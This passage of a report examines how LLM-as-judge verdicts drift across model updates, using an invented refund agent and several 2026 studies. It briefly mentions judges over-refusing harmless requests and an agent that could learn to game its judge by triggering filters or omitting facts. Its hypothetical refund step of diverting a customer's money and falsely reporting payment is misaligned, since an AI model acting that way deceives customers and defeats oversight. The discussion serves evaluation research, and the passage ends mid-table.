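Users can also misidentify what has changed. When OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of people protested that the newer models had lost its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by comparing GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist designed 14 conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, each with ten scripted user messages. Each model went through every conversation five times, and a judge model scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

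Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crisis detection rose from 8.41 to 9.20. Advice safety, which falls when a model gives harmful advice or strays into matters that need a professional, dropped from 9.70 to 9.28. The scores for o4-mini were in between on all three measures. The weighted overall score did not change significantly (9.07 to 9.20), so it did not reveal the rise in crisis detection or the drop in advice safety.

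The averages also understate the changes in individual conversations. When a minor began disclosing self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 on crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, advice safety fell from 9.68 to 7.64. A developer who chose GPT-5-mini for its better crisis detection could have missed this drop by looking only at the total.

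The finding on empathy is less secure than the title suggests. All three models scored close to the maximum, leaving little room for differences, and the judge's empathy scores may not capture what users missed. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, so it is not a direct replacement for GPT-4o. The study tested how models treat people in distress, so it does not show how their moral verdicts changed. It does show that complaints about a new version's tone can distract from a larger change in its safety behaviour.

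### Whether an improvement counts as drift

Drift covers any change beyond rerun noise, including improvements. A reasonable objection is that the word suggests the old version was right and the new one is worse. If the old refund judge approved steps because the agent sounded confident, a less sycophantic version that stops them is doing what the retailer wanted from the start. A team that treated every changed verdict as a fault might reject the update and keep the sycophantic judge.

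But a correction can still break a system that had adapted to the error. Suppose the retailer noticed that its judge typically scored the agent's steps two points too high, and raised the threshold from 6 to 8 to compensate. The provider then fixes the flattery. A sound step that used to score 8 now scores 6, and the agent stops because the threshold is still 8.

Intentional changes in a release are also hard to tell from unintentional ones. According to the passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. The adjustment was deliberate, but OpenAI made it in response to a change it had not wanted. A retailer comparing GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 would see the combined effect of both changes. The protein laboratory whose judge refused more harmless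 requests after the move to Opus 4.7 would have lost the same verdicts whether or not Anthropic had planned the extra refusals.

Providers' aims for an update are also much more general than the verdicts it affects. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant "Not a huge change". That may be fair for someone using ChatGPT, but OpenAI had no particular intention about how the model would score a refund step.

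It is better to count intended changes as drift and judge separately whether they are improvements. Knowing which changes the provider intended then helps the retailer decide what to do. If the provider announced that the new version would flatter less, and staff who review the changed verdicts prefer the new ones, the retailer should keep the new judge and reset its threshold. If verdicts have also changed on matters the provider did not mention, the retailer has a reason to stay on the old version, if it is still available, while it investigates.

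## Replacing the judge in a scoring pipeline: three open-weight model updates

If a new judge scores everything higher or lower than the old one, the retailer can reset its threshold, but this works only if both judges rank refund steps in much the same order. The best evidence on whether updates preserve the order comes from judges of research proposals, conference papers and school essays. These tasks aren't moral, but somebody could act on the scores much as the refund agent does, by comparing them with a fixed cutoff.

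In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested one update in each of three open-weight families: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. They identified each model by its revision hash, a code for one exact set of files, and ran the models themselves, so no provider could have changed them between runs. Both versions in each pair scored the same research proposals with the same prompt, partly to check a common assumption that newer judges are harsher.

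The proposals came from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of study plans extracted, without their results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A proposal counts as sound if its experiments could properly test its hypothesis. Most of the soundness labels come from the conference's reviewers, who had read the full papers, so a label may reflect evidence that the judge never saw.

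### Three ways a new judge can differ

Zhang and Yang treat a judge as a measuring instrument. Its score for a case x is

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of case x on several criteria, w is the weight it puts on each criterion, and b is a constant added to every total. The function g turns the total into a score, and a higher total always gives a higher score. Each version has its own w, b and g.

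Suppose the refund judge has two criteria, fairness to the customer (weighted 0.3) and compliance with the shop's policy (weighted 0.7). Paying a claim that is three days late might score 9 for fairness and 3 for compliance, for a total of 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.8. Rejecting the claim without mentioning that managers can make exceptions might score 3 for fairness and 9 for compliance, for a total of 7.2.

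If an update lowers b by 2, the totals shift to 2.8 and 5.2 but keep their order. If the update swaps the two weights instead, the totals become 7.2 and 4.8, and their order reverses. If it flattens g, the judge may still assess the steps differently but report a score of 7 for both.

Recalibration means converting one judge's scores into another's with a fixed rule, such as "add 2". It cannot undo a change in the weights. For example, another step rates 2 for fairness and 6 for compliance, which gives it an old total of 4.8, the same as paying the late claim. With the weights swapped, it gets 3.2 and paying the late claim gets 7.2. No fixed rule can turn 4.8 into both 3.2 and 7.2. Zhang and Yang prove more generally that if the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones, and the cases are varied enough, some pairs of cases must change order in the ranking.

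The formula is a simplification, since a language model may not contain a list of weights. Zhang and Yang infer the kind of change from the pattern of scores.

### Ten refund steps and three new judges

The invented scores below show how each kind of change would affect the refund agent, which proceeds when the score is 6 or higher. Scores in bold would reverse the old judge's decision.

| Refund step | Old judge | Shifted scale | Changed order | Lost discrimination |
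|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a valid claim in full | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Ask for a photo of the damage | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Turn down a claim that is a year late | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Turn down a claim that is three days late, and mention that managers can make exceptions | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Turn down the same claim without mentioning exceptions | 7 | **5** | **5** | 7 |
| Open the customer's full purchase history | 7 | **5** | 7 | 7 |
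| Offer store credit and mention cash only if asked | 6 | **4** | **4** | 7 |
| Pay a claim that is three days late without asking a manager | 5 | 3 | **7** | **7** |
| Let the customer keep a broken item that the policy says to return | 4 | 2 | **7** | **7** |
| Send the refund to a different account and tell the customer they have been paid | 2 | 0 | 2 | **7** |

The judge with the shifted scale stops three more steps than the old one. Adding 2 to its scores, or lowering the threshold to 4, restores all ten decisions.

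No such correction works for the judge with the changed order. It gives 7 to opening the purchase history, paying the late claim and letting the customer keep the broken item. The old judge allowed only the first of these steps, but a rule based on the score alone has to treat all three alike. The retailer could easily miss this change, because the average score is still 6.7 and seven steps still pass. The retailer might also prefer the new order, which is kinder to customers and harder on an agent that keeps quiet about exceptions. Staff would have to look at the four changed decisions to find out whether it does.

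The judge that now gives nearly every step the same score lets the agent divert a customer's money. Its average is 7.1, only 0.4 higher than the old judge's, so comparing averages would make it look like a much safer replacement than the judge with the shifted scale. Raising the threshold to 8 would stop nine of the ten steps, and no rule based on the scores could separate those nine, because their scores are identical.

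### What the updates did to Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Zhang and Yang measured changes in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the scores spread. They measured agreement on order with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two judges rank everything identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The comparison of sound and flawed proposals uses 24 hand-picked cases, and the other rows use 220 to 300 ordinary ones.

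| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.33 SD higher | 0.11 SD lower (could be chance) | 0.45 SD higher |
| Gap between sound and flawed proposals | 1.88 to 3.17 SD | 1.00 to 3.92 SD | 0.73 to 0.24 SD |
| Agreement on order (tau) | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

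Two of the three averages rose, so newer judges are not always harsher. Three updates are too few to show that they are usually more lenient.

Of the three updates, Qwen's came closest to shifting all scores by the same amount. The new version was about half a point more lenient and better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. But the update also changed the ranking, replacing about 12 percentage points more of the proposals in the top 30% than the 24% to 29% replaced by rerunning a single Qwen version.

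Gemma's ranking of the proposals changed much more, which its average score did not show. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the top third. By one measure this was a clear improvement, because Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. A pipeline that switched to Gemma 4 would also have selected a substantially different set of winners.

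Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but the rest of its output looked normal. All 252 answers checked were in the right format, and the written reasons were specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, which its predecessor had failed to do. The fault was in how it turned its assessment into a score. If the refund judge failed in this way, staff who read its explanations would probably think it was working well.

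The 59% figure overstates the effect of the Mistral update. Version 3.1 was already noisy, and rerunning it changed 38% of its top 30%. Version 3.2 gives so many proposals the same score that the tie-breaking method largely decides which ones make the top 30%. A later analysis by Zhang and Yang compared each update with reruns of both versions, and attributed about 14 percentage points of change to the Mistral update and 35 to Gemma's. Those figures imply total changes of about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma, which don't match the table, perhaps because the two analyses broke ties differently. The 93% figure doesn't have this problem and is better evidence that Mistral's scores had stopped being useful.

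The failure also depended on the prompt and the task. On 48 of the proposals, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reduced the share that got the most common score from 90% to 65%, though the scores still varied much less than the old version's. Changing the randomness setting made little difference. On 48 code samples, half of which had a bug, version 3.2 was much more lenient than 3.1 but still distinguished good code from bad.

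A prompt can cause a similar failure without any update. Ho and colleagues told 12 models to rate a proposal as unsound unless it was clearly strong. Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate, while GPT-5.4 rejected nearly every proposal, sound or not. If a retailer tuned a strict prompt for one judge and kept it after switching models, the new judge could be useless.

These results also show that recalibration can restore only part of the old scoring. On Qwen, a straight-line conversion fitted to 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three quarters of the difference in average scores. But for both Qwen and Gemma, even a line fitted to all 220 proposals removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved. After recalibrating, the retailer might get its old approval rate back, but with different refund steps approved.

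### Giving both versions the same facts

Two versions might disagree because one knows more. Qwen 3.6, for example, recognised 29% of the papers behind the proposals it was tested on, while Qwen 3.5 recognised 12%. If this explained the disagreement, giving both versions the same information should remove it. Zhang and Yang added a short list of facts, such as which datasets the study would use, to each of 128 proposals and had both versions of Qwen or Gemma score the proposal again.

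The facts closed 0.06 SD of the gap, which could be chance, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 SD or more. A placebo list of general statements about the research field closed at least as much. Any small effect of the lists therefore came from adding text, not from its content.

This result is narrow because the lists deliberately left out judgements and touched on only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had identified. Zhang and Yang also tried short lists of defects, which covered about 29% of the weaknesses. These narrowed the gap for Qwen, did little for Gemma and failed to help in a planned repeat with Mistral. Nobody has tested facts that an expert chose for their importance to the decision.

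The retailer is therefore unlikely to make two model versions agree by adding the order date and price to each refund step. It might succeed by adding that the customer was in hospital on the day of the deadline, because that bears directly on whether refusing the claim is fair.

Extra text can also mislead some versions of a judge more than others. When Zhang and Yang added a list of another proposal's defects to a sound proposal, Qwen 3.5 lowered its score by 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6 lowered it by 0.30. Qwen 3.6 would be safer for a refund system whose records sometimes get attached to the wrong customer.

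### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose a test to run before a new judge scores anything that matters. It uses an anchor set of 48 proposals: 12 known to be sound, 12 known to be flawed, and 24 ordinary ones. Both versions score them several times, which takes about 200 calls. The developer then asks three questions in this order:

| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
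| Has the new judge stopped discriminating? | More than half the cases get one score, or sound and flawed cases differ by less than 0.30 SD | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a rerun | Rescore the cases with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has only the scale shifted? | More than 10% of cases cross the acceptance line | Recalibrate |

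The order of the questions matters because a collapsed judge's average score can also shift, and recalibrating that judge would achieve nothing. In the refund system, rescoring would mean running a large sample of stored steps through the new judge and having staff choose a threshold from the results, without converting the old scores.

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after most of the results for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral were in, so those results cannot validate them. They then kept the thresholds fixed and tried the audit on two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the acceptance line, which was also a score of 6. DeepSeek's v4-pro was more lenient than the cheaper v4-flash, and 16.7% crossed. Neither new judge had lost discrimination, and the audit's recommendation for both was recalibration.

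The audit is better at identifying the kind of change than its size. A larger test of the GPT pair supports the audit's diagnosis but shows that it underestimated the change. The update changed the decision on 33% of 220 ordinary proposals, and on 19% after recalibration. The audit overestimated the change for Gemma, where the shift was 0.30 SD on the anchors but 0.11 SD on ordinary proposals.

The table's question about order is also too strict to follow literally. In both the Qwen pair and the GPT pair, the two versions agreed with each other on the anchors slightly less than either agreed with itself when rerun. According to the table, the developer should rescore in both cases, but Zhang and Yang treat both as candidates for recalibration. The retailer would do better to decide in advance how many reversed decisions it can tolerate, and to rescore if the update reverses more than that,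 after subtracting the reversals expected from rerunning the same model.

About 24 anchors are enough when the new judge is working properly, provided they include both good and bad cases. When Zhang and Yang drew sets of eight anchors at random, 62% of the sets could not be used to compare sound and flawed proposals. Collapsed judges are harder to detect with this comparison. Mistral's gap of 0.24 SD was so close to the limit of 0.30 that about half of the resampled anchor sets would have missed the collapse, while the share of identical scores showed it unmistakably.

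Switching to another provider's judge is likely to be more disruptive for a retailer than adopting the new version it withheld. Across 12 pairs of judges from different families, Zhang and Yang found that 40% to 77% of the items in the top 30% changed. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han (2026) had five judges from three providers compare chatbots' answers. Agreement between the judges' rankings of the chatbots and the human ranking ranged from a tau of 0.17 to 0.89.

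### Conference papers and school essays

Commercial models that reviewed conference papers showed much larger shifts. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave 20 models papers that ICLR was still considering, so no model could have known the outcome. The models used the conference's form, on which a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 favours acceptance.

| | Papers | Earlier version accepts | Later version accepts | Drop (points) |
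|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% | 52 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% | 53 |

No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. Random variation between runs cannot account for this. When Guo reran models on a smaller sample of 22 to 24 papers, between 0 and 5 papers switched between acceptance and rejection, depending on the model. On a different sample, Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 14%, while about 30% of the human reviews favoured acceptance, so the later version is not simply more accurate.

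The rating scale made the effect larger. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so a modest change in severity could move a large share of papers across the threshold. The refund judge's scale from 0 to 10 would be less sensitive to such a change only if the judge used most of the scale.

The ranking of papers changed less between versions than the acceptance rate did. Guo also asked each model for a paper's percentile among all submissions. These percentiles had a correlation of 0.73 between Opus 4.6 and 5.5, compared with 0.94 and 0.87 when the same version ran twice. If each version accepted its own top 30%, the two would agree on about 46 of 56 papers, whereas two random selections of that size would agree on about 32. With their raw ratings, the versions agreed on only 32. Giving each version its own cutoff would therefore remove much of the disagreement, but about ten papers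 would still get different decisions. Nobody can check which version better predicts ICLR's own decisions until the conference announces them on 16 December 2026.

Telling the judge what share of cases to accept did not help. When the prompt stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A retailer that writes "most refund steps are acceptable" into its prompt cannot be sure that two versions will interpret the sentence the same way.

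Guo then separated the criticism from the scoring by removing the ratings from each version's reviews and having both versions rate the remaining text. Replacing Opus 4.6's criticisms with Opus 5.5's lowered acceptance by 35 points on average, whichever version did the rating. The drop was 51 points for Gemini. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and another model found support in the paper for 83% of them. Opus 4.6 listed a median of 12, of which 87% had support. The newer version was therefore harsher largely because it raised more objections, most of which were fair.

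Zhang and Yang found something similar in their proposals. When a proposal's score moved by at least a point, the two versions made essentially the same arguments in only 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. This weakens the view that a judge's assessments stay fixed and only their weights change. It also makes recalibration less promising, since a conversion rule can't account for the new objections.

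The marking of school essays shows that the direction of a shift is hard to predict even within one model family. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Change of judge | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
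| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next, so a school using it to follow pupils over time could have seen scores fall by 133 points with no change in the pupils' writing. Adjusting each version against 100 essays marked by people removed almost all of the average fall, but individual marks were still unreliable. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite disagreed with the human result on 57% of essays before the adjustment and 26% afterwards.

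A judge's severity on one task is also a poor predictor of its severity on another. Opus 4.6 marked the essays 147 points below the human marks, which made it one of the harshest judges in Sunkavalli's study. But it marked the conference papers far more generously than the human reviewers did.

### From quality scores to moral verdicts

The argument about recalibration is arithmetic, so it applies to moral judging without further testing. If a new moral judge reverses the order of two refund steps, no conversion of its scores will restore the original order. As with other judges, the order and spread of the scores need to be checked, not only the average.

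The sizes and directions of the shifts did not carry over from proposals to code or from essays to papers, so there is no good reason to expect them to hold for refunds. They can also depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied another non-moral task, grading how well a passage answers a search query. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement with human grades on one set of queries fell from 56% to 36% under a direct prompt but rose from 39% to 45% under a question-by-question rubric.

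Some updates may change little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four successive releases of the Chinese model MiniMax on judging tasks and found no reliable change in accuracy from one to the next. But individual verdicts can change even when overall accuracy does not. In the search task, the newest version of Gemini Flash Lite that Yu and colleagues tested was more accurate overall than its predecessor, yet it got 5.7% of cases wrong that its predecessor had got right.

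The closest evidence from a value-laden task comes from toxicity scoring. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the output of well-known language models with an updated version of Perspective, a commercial toxicity scorer, and the ranking of the models changed. Perspective is a specialised classifier rather than a prompted language model, but whether a remark is toxic is much closer to a moral question than whether an experiment is sound.

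A changed order is plausible in moral judging because models appear to weigh moral concerns differently. In most of the families that Kirgis compared, larger and more capable models gave more weight to care, fairness and liberty, and less to loyalty and authority. A refund judge that changed in this way could start to approve late payments to grieving customers and object when the agent withholds information because the shop told it to, much like the judge with the changed order in the refund table. Kirgis did not test updates under controlled conditions, so these results are a reason to look for the effect but do not show how often it occurs.

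Measuring how a model ranks moral violations needs particular care, because irrelevant details can change the ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pairs of violations, such as physical cruelty and disloyalty, asking which was worse. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or how the answers contradicted one another, in 26 of 30 sets. In one set for Grok, physical harm went from the worst of seven kinds of violation to the second least serious.

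Averaging would hide the problem without solving it. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models produced nearly the same sensible ranking, but for three of them the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Two versions of a judge could likewise look interchangeable on average but disagree about particular refunds. The models in this test answered without reasoning first, so a judge that reasons may be more consistent.

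Weak discrimination can also occur in moral scoring. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) includes a scenario in which a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. When "things for themselves" became "food for their children", the average human rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from 3.70 to 3.81. This is one example from one model, and no update caused it, but it suggests that a useful anchor would be a pair of refund steps with almost the same wording that any reasonable person would judge differently.

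The retailer needs people to agree on contested moral cases only when it wants to know which version's order is better. To check for lost discrimination, it needs only clear cases, such as paying a valid claim and diverting a customer's money. To check whether the order has changed, it needs no correct answers, because it compares the versions with each other and with their own reruns. Recalibrating to the old judge doesn't require correct answers either, but it preserves the old judge's standards, including its mistakes.

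An audit of a moral judge would also need a fourth question, about refusals, which were very rare in the studies of proposals and essays. If the new judge scores 40 of 48 anchors sensibly and refuses the other eight, an audit that ignores refusals could recommend recalibrating a judge that stops the agent on one step in six.

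## An agent that learns from a GPT-4o judge

The refund agent follows its judge but doesn't learn from it, so restoring the old judge would restore the agent's old behaviour. An agent that learns to suit its judge is harder to restore. Liu (2026) studied such agents on non-moral tasks in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. With GPT-4o as the judge, an effect that was strong in May 2026 had vanished in June, although the model identifier was the same.

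The agent answers questions using the model DeepSeek-chat and has 11 strategies, each a short instruction such as "solve step by step" or "cite specific evidence". A strategy's weight is the probability that the agent picks it, and all 11 weights start equal. In each round, the agent writes one answer with the strategy it picked and another with the step-by-step strategy, and the judge chooses between them. Under the update rule in a companion paper, *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (Liu, 2026), a win multiplies the picked strategy's weight by 1.08, and any other result multiplies it by 0.96. The program then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

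Suppose the refund agent learned in this way how to answer late claims, and its judge preferred a curt rejection 20 times. The weight of curt rejections would grow 4.7-fold relative to replies the agent had not tried. If the retailer then installed a judge that ruled against every curt rejection, the agent would have to send about 38 more of them before their weight returned to its starting value.

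Liu measured how far habits learned on one kind of task carry over to another. One agent trains for 30 rounds on visual tasks, which in most of the experiments are only descriptions in words. Another trains for 30 rounds on text tasks and then 30 on visual ones. The coupling between the two kinds of task is

γ = ‖w(text, then visual) − w(visual only)‖ / ‖w(visual only)‖

where w is an agent's final list of weights and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. With three strategies and final weights of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), γ is 0.42 / 0.62, or about 0.69. Zero means that the earlier training left no trace, and Liu calls anything above 0.5 strong. A developer could use the same formula to measure what a replaced judge leaves behind, by comparing an agent that trained under the old judge and then the new one with an agent that trained only under the new one.

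### Eight zeros in June

In May, eight runs with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` as the judge had an average coupling of 1.176, ranging from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, the same protocol and model identifier gave a coupling of zero in all eight runs. The coupling was also zero when the agent trained on visual tasks first. Liu concludes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update".

The May and June figures are too far apart to be explained by chance, but the results don't identify the cause, and a coupling of zero is suspicious. A judge with new preferences, or one that chose at random, would still produce wins and losses, and these would change the weights. The agent with both kinds of training has had 60 rounds and the other has had 30. For their weights to match exactly, the 30 extra wins and losses would have to fall evenly on 11 strategies, and 30 is not divisible by 11. Rounding doesn't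 explain the zeros either, because even one unmatched loss would give a coupling of about 0.01.

If the program followed the published rule, many or all of the 960 rounds in June did not change the weights. This makes three explanations less likely. A judge that always chose the first answer would still have changed the weights, because the two answers alternated in position. A refusal or a garbled verdict would have counted as a loss, which would also have changed them. A filter that blocked a few topics would not have affected the other rounds. The most likely fault is that the requests to the judge failed, or that the program could not read the replies and skipped those rounds.

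Two details in the papers support this. Another GPT-4o run ended with all its weights equal and an accuracy of zero, and Liu excluded it as a data artefact. In the companion paper, a series of runs with Qwen-plus as the judge stopped early because the API account was unpaid, and Liu counted only the five non-zero runs out of seven as valid. Liu therefore treated a zero as a failed run in one experiment but as a finding in the other.

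However, the program may not have followed the published rule. Under that rule, a strategy that won all 16 rounds of Liu's first test would reach a weight of about 26%, but the companion paper reports 48%. If the real updates were larger, every agent might have settled on the same strategy, which could also give a coupling of zero. Liu suggests this explanation for zeros with another judge. If that happened here, a changed model would still be a possible cause.

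The best evidence against a silent update is a rerun on 27 June. The June zeros had come through api2d, an intermediary that forwards requests to the model. Liu requested the same model identifier through another service, DMXAPI, and found non-zero coupling in all ten runs. The average was 1.25 with the original rule and 1.01 with a rule that gave wins and losses equal force. If an OpenAI update had removed the coupling, it must have been undone by then or never have reached DMXAPI. A fault at api2d, or a different model behind it, is a simpler explanation. Liu calls the rerun an official API replication in one passage, but says in another that official replication "was not attempted".

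The stored June weights would help explain the zero. If all eleven are equal, no verdict reached the agent, whereas a single weight close to 1 would mean that the agent had settled on one strategy. The judge's raw replies would then show whether the judge was working. If it was, the next test would be to send the same pairs of stored answers to GPT-4o on the same day, both through api2d and directly through OpenAI. The test needs stored answers because Liu doesn't give a version for DeepSeek-chat, which could also have changed between May and June.

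The experiment is weak evidence of silent drift, but it points to a different risk. If the retailer checked only whether its agent's habits were changing, it could not tell a judge that had stopped working from a consistent one.

### How changed verdicts add up

A flip rate describes single verdicts, but one task can need many. Suppose that 5% of verdicts change between two versions, each independently of the others, and that the agent consults the judge 20 times to settle a complicated refund. The chance of at least one changed verdict is

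1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. If the old judge approved all 20 steps, any change is a stop, so nearly two thirds of the refunds that used to go through would now halt somewhere. To keep that share below 10%, the flip rate would have to be about 0.5%.

The update may not have caused all of this. If the old judge changed 2% of its verdicts on a rerun, 33% of these refunds would contain a changed verdict even without the update.

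Changes that occur together affect fewer refunds and can be easier to miss. Suppose one refund in ten is a late claim, and the new judge changes half of its verdicts on late claims and none of its other verdicts. The average flip rate is still 5%, but only about 10% of refunds contain a changed verdict. Each of those has about ten changes, and they all affect customers who claim late. A test on 20 randomly chosen refunds would have a 12% chance of including no late claims and so missing the changes, but it would almost certainly detect independent changes.

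Replaying stored steps also leaves out what happens after a verdict changes. If the new judge stops a payment and the agent asks for a photo instead, the old records may not contain the agent's next question to the judge.

When an agent learns from a judge, scattered changes in the judge's verdicts partly cancel out, but changes in the same direction build up. Under Liu's rule, a strategy grows in the long run, relative to strategies the agent leaves alone, if it wins more than about 35% of its comparisons. An update that raised the win rate of curt rejections from 33% to 38% would therefore make them slowly increase instead of slowly declining.

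### When the judge declines

An agent can also lose verdicts on the cases where it most needs them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, used language models to classify how 16 other models responded to harmful requests. This task differs from moral judging, but the judge has to read similar material. Their main judge was GPT-5.5, and they checked it against Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 request-response pairs that people had already labelled.

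Anthropic's filter blocked Opus 4.8 on five of the 100 pairs. Three contained the same request for malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency. The other two were about releasing carbon monoxide and attacking civilians with drones. Four of the five responses had not done what the user asked, so in those cases the filter prevented the judge from classifying a refusal.

GPT-5.5 classified all 100 pairs, although it failed on 17 of the 3,200 in the main study. Its agreement with the human labels on whether a response had complied was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Opus 4.8 scored 0.85, but only on the 95 pairs it classified. A developer who compared the two judges on agreement alone would not know that Opus 4.8 returned nothing on some of the most serious cases.

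How much a missing verdict harms the retailer depends on what the program does next. Suppose 40 refund steps a month involve threats or injuries, and the old judge stops 30 and approves 10. The provider then tightens its filter, leaving half of each group without a verdict.

| When no verdict arrives, the agent | 15 steps the old judge would have stopped | 5 steps the old judge would have approved |
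|---|---|---|
| Carries on | Go ahead unchecked | Go ahead as before |
| Stops and asks staff | Remain stopped | Wait for staff |

Stopping is clearly better here, though it causes five delays. The same rule would hold up more harmless work at the protein laboratory, because most of the requests that Opus 4.7 newly refused were harmless. But a judge behind the same filter would also decline to judge the dangerous designs, so an agent that carried on after a refusal would build those unchecked too. The laboratory would do better to have a person review the stopped steps than to treat a refusal as permission.

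Either rule can also teach a learning agent unwanted behaviour. If a missing answer counts as permission, the agent may learn to describe its steps in words that trigger the filter. If a missing answer counts as a loss, as in Liu's rule, the agent may learn to leave the customer's injury out of the description.

### A benchmark with three named judges

Model judges also score the ethical conduct of other models. *Philosophy Bench* (Brady, 2026) tests agents in 100 simulated workplace scenarios in which the action with the best outcome breaks a rule. In one example, described in The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, a doctor wants to bypass protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study.

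Three judges, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the record of what the agent did and vote on which of three to five prewritten descriptions fits it best. A description scores −1 if the agent kept the rule, +1 if it broke the rule for the better outcome, and 0 if it compromised. The judges don't see the scores. Refusals, evasions and incompetent attempts count as "botched" and get no score. The average therefore shows whether a model leans towards keeping the rule or breaking it for the better outcome, and doesn't measure how ethical the model is.

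The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of requests that would break a moral duty, while Grok 4.2 was the most focused on outcomes. Opus 4.7 is also one of the judges, so it helps grade its own responses.

These scores depend on three model versions that their providers will eventually retire. Brady warns that exact results will drift because `claude-opus-4-7` is an alias, but that name, like `claude-sonnet-4-6`, probably refers to a fixed snapshot. Retirement is the more serious problem, because a retired version can no longer be used as a judge.

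Majority voting limits the effect of replacing one of the three judges. If the other two agree on a scenario, the replacement cannot change the result. Suppose they agree on 85 of the 100 scenarios and all answers are valid. At most 15 results can change, each by no more than 2 points, so the average can change by at most 0.3 points. This limit no longer holds once a second judge is replaced.

A new judge could also differ on whether a model kept a rule or botched the task. Suppose the old panel scored a model −1 on 60 scenarios, 0 on 10 and +1 on 20, and called 10 botched. The average over the 90 scored scenarios is −0.44. If a new panel reclassified ten of the −1 results as botched because it considered them evasions, the average would be −0.38 and the botched rate would double, although the model's behaviour had not changed. Such a change is especially likely to affect models that refuse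 rather than lie, as Claude often does in these scenarios.

Another reason to test a replacement judge first is that it may be harsher or more lenient than GPT-4o. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared the scores, from 1 to 10, that 16 models gave to 2,904 records of coding agents' work, and found that some models were systematically harsher than others. This probably affects votes on descriptions less than it affects numerical scores, but a harsher judge could still choose the description "broke the rule" where another would choose one that describes a compromise.

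The benchmark's software saves each agent's record before the judges vote, so a new panel can judge the old records. Any difference from the old results, beyond rerun noise, would then come from the judges. But the public repository includes records only for Opus 4.7 and directs requests for other models' data to Brady. Once a tested model is retired as well, nobody can generate new records for it, so a new panel can rescore it only if somebody has kept the old ones.

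## Fixing the model version, and what still varies

Developers use "pinning" for several arrangements, which fix different parts of a judge. The table lists four that the retailer could use, from loosest to strictest.

| Arrangement | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
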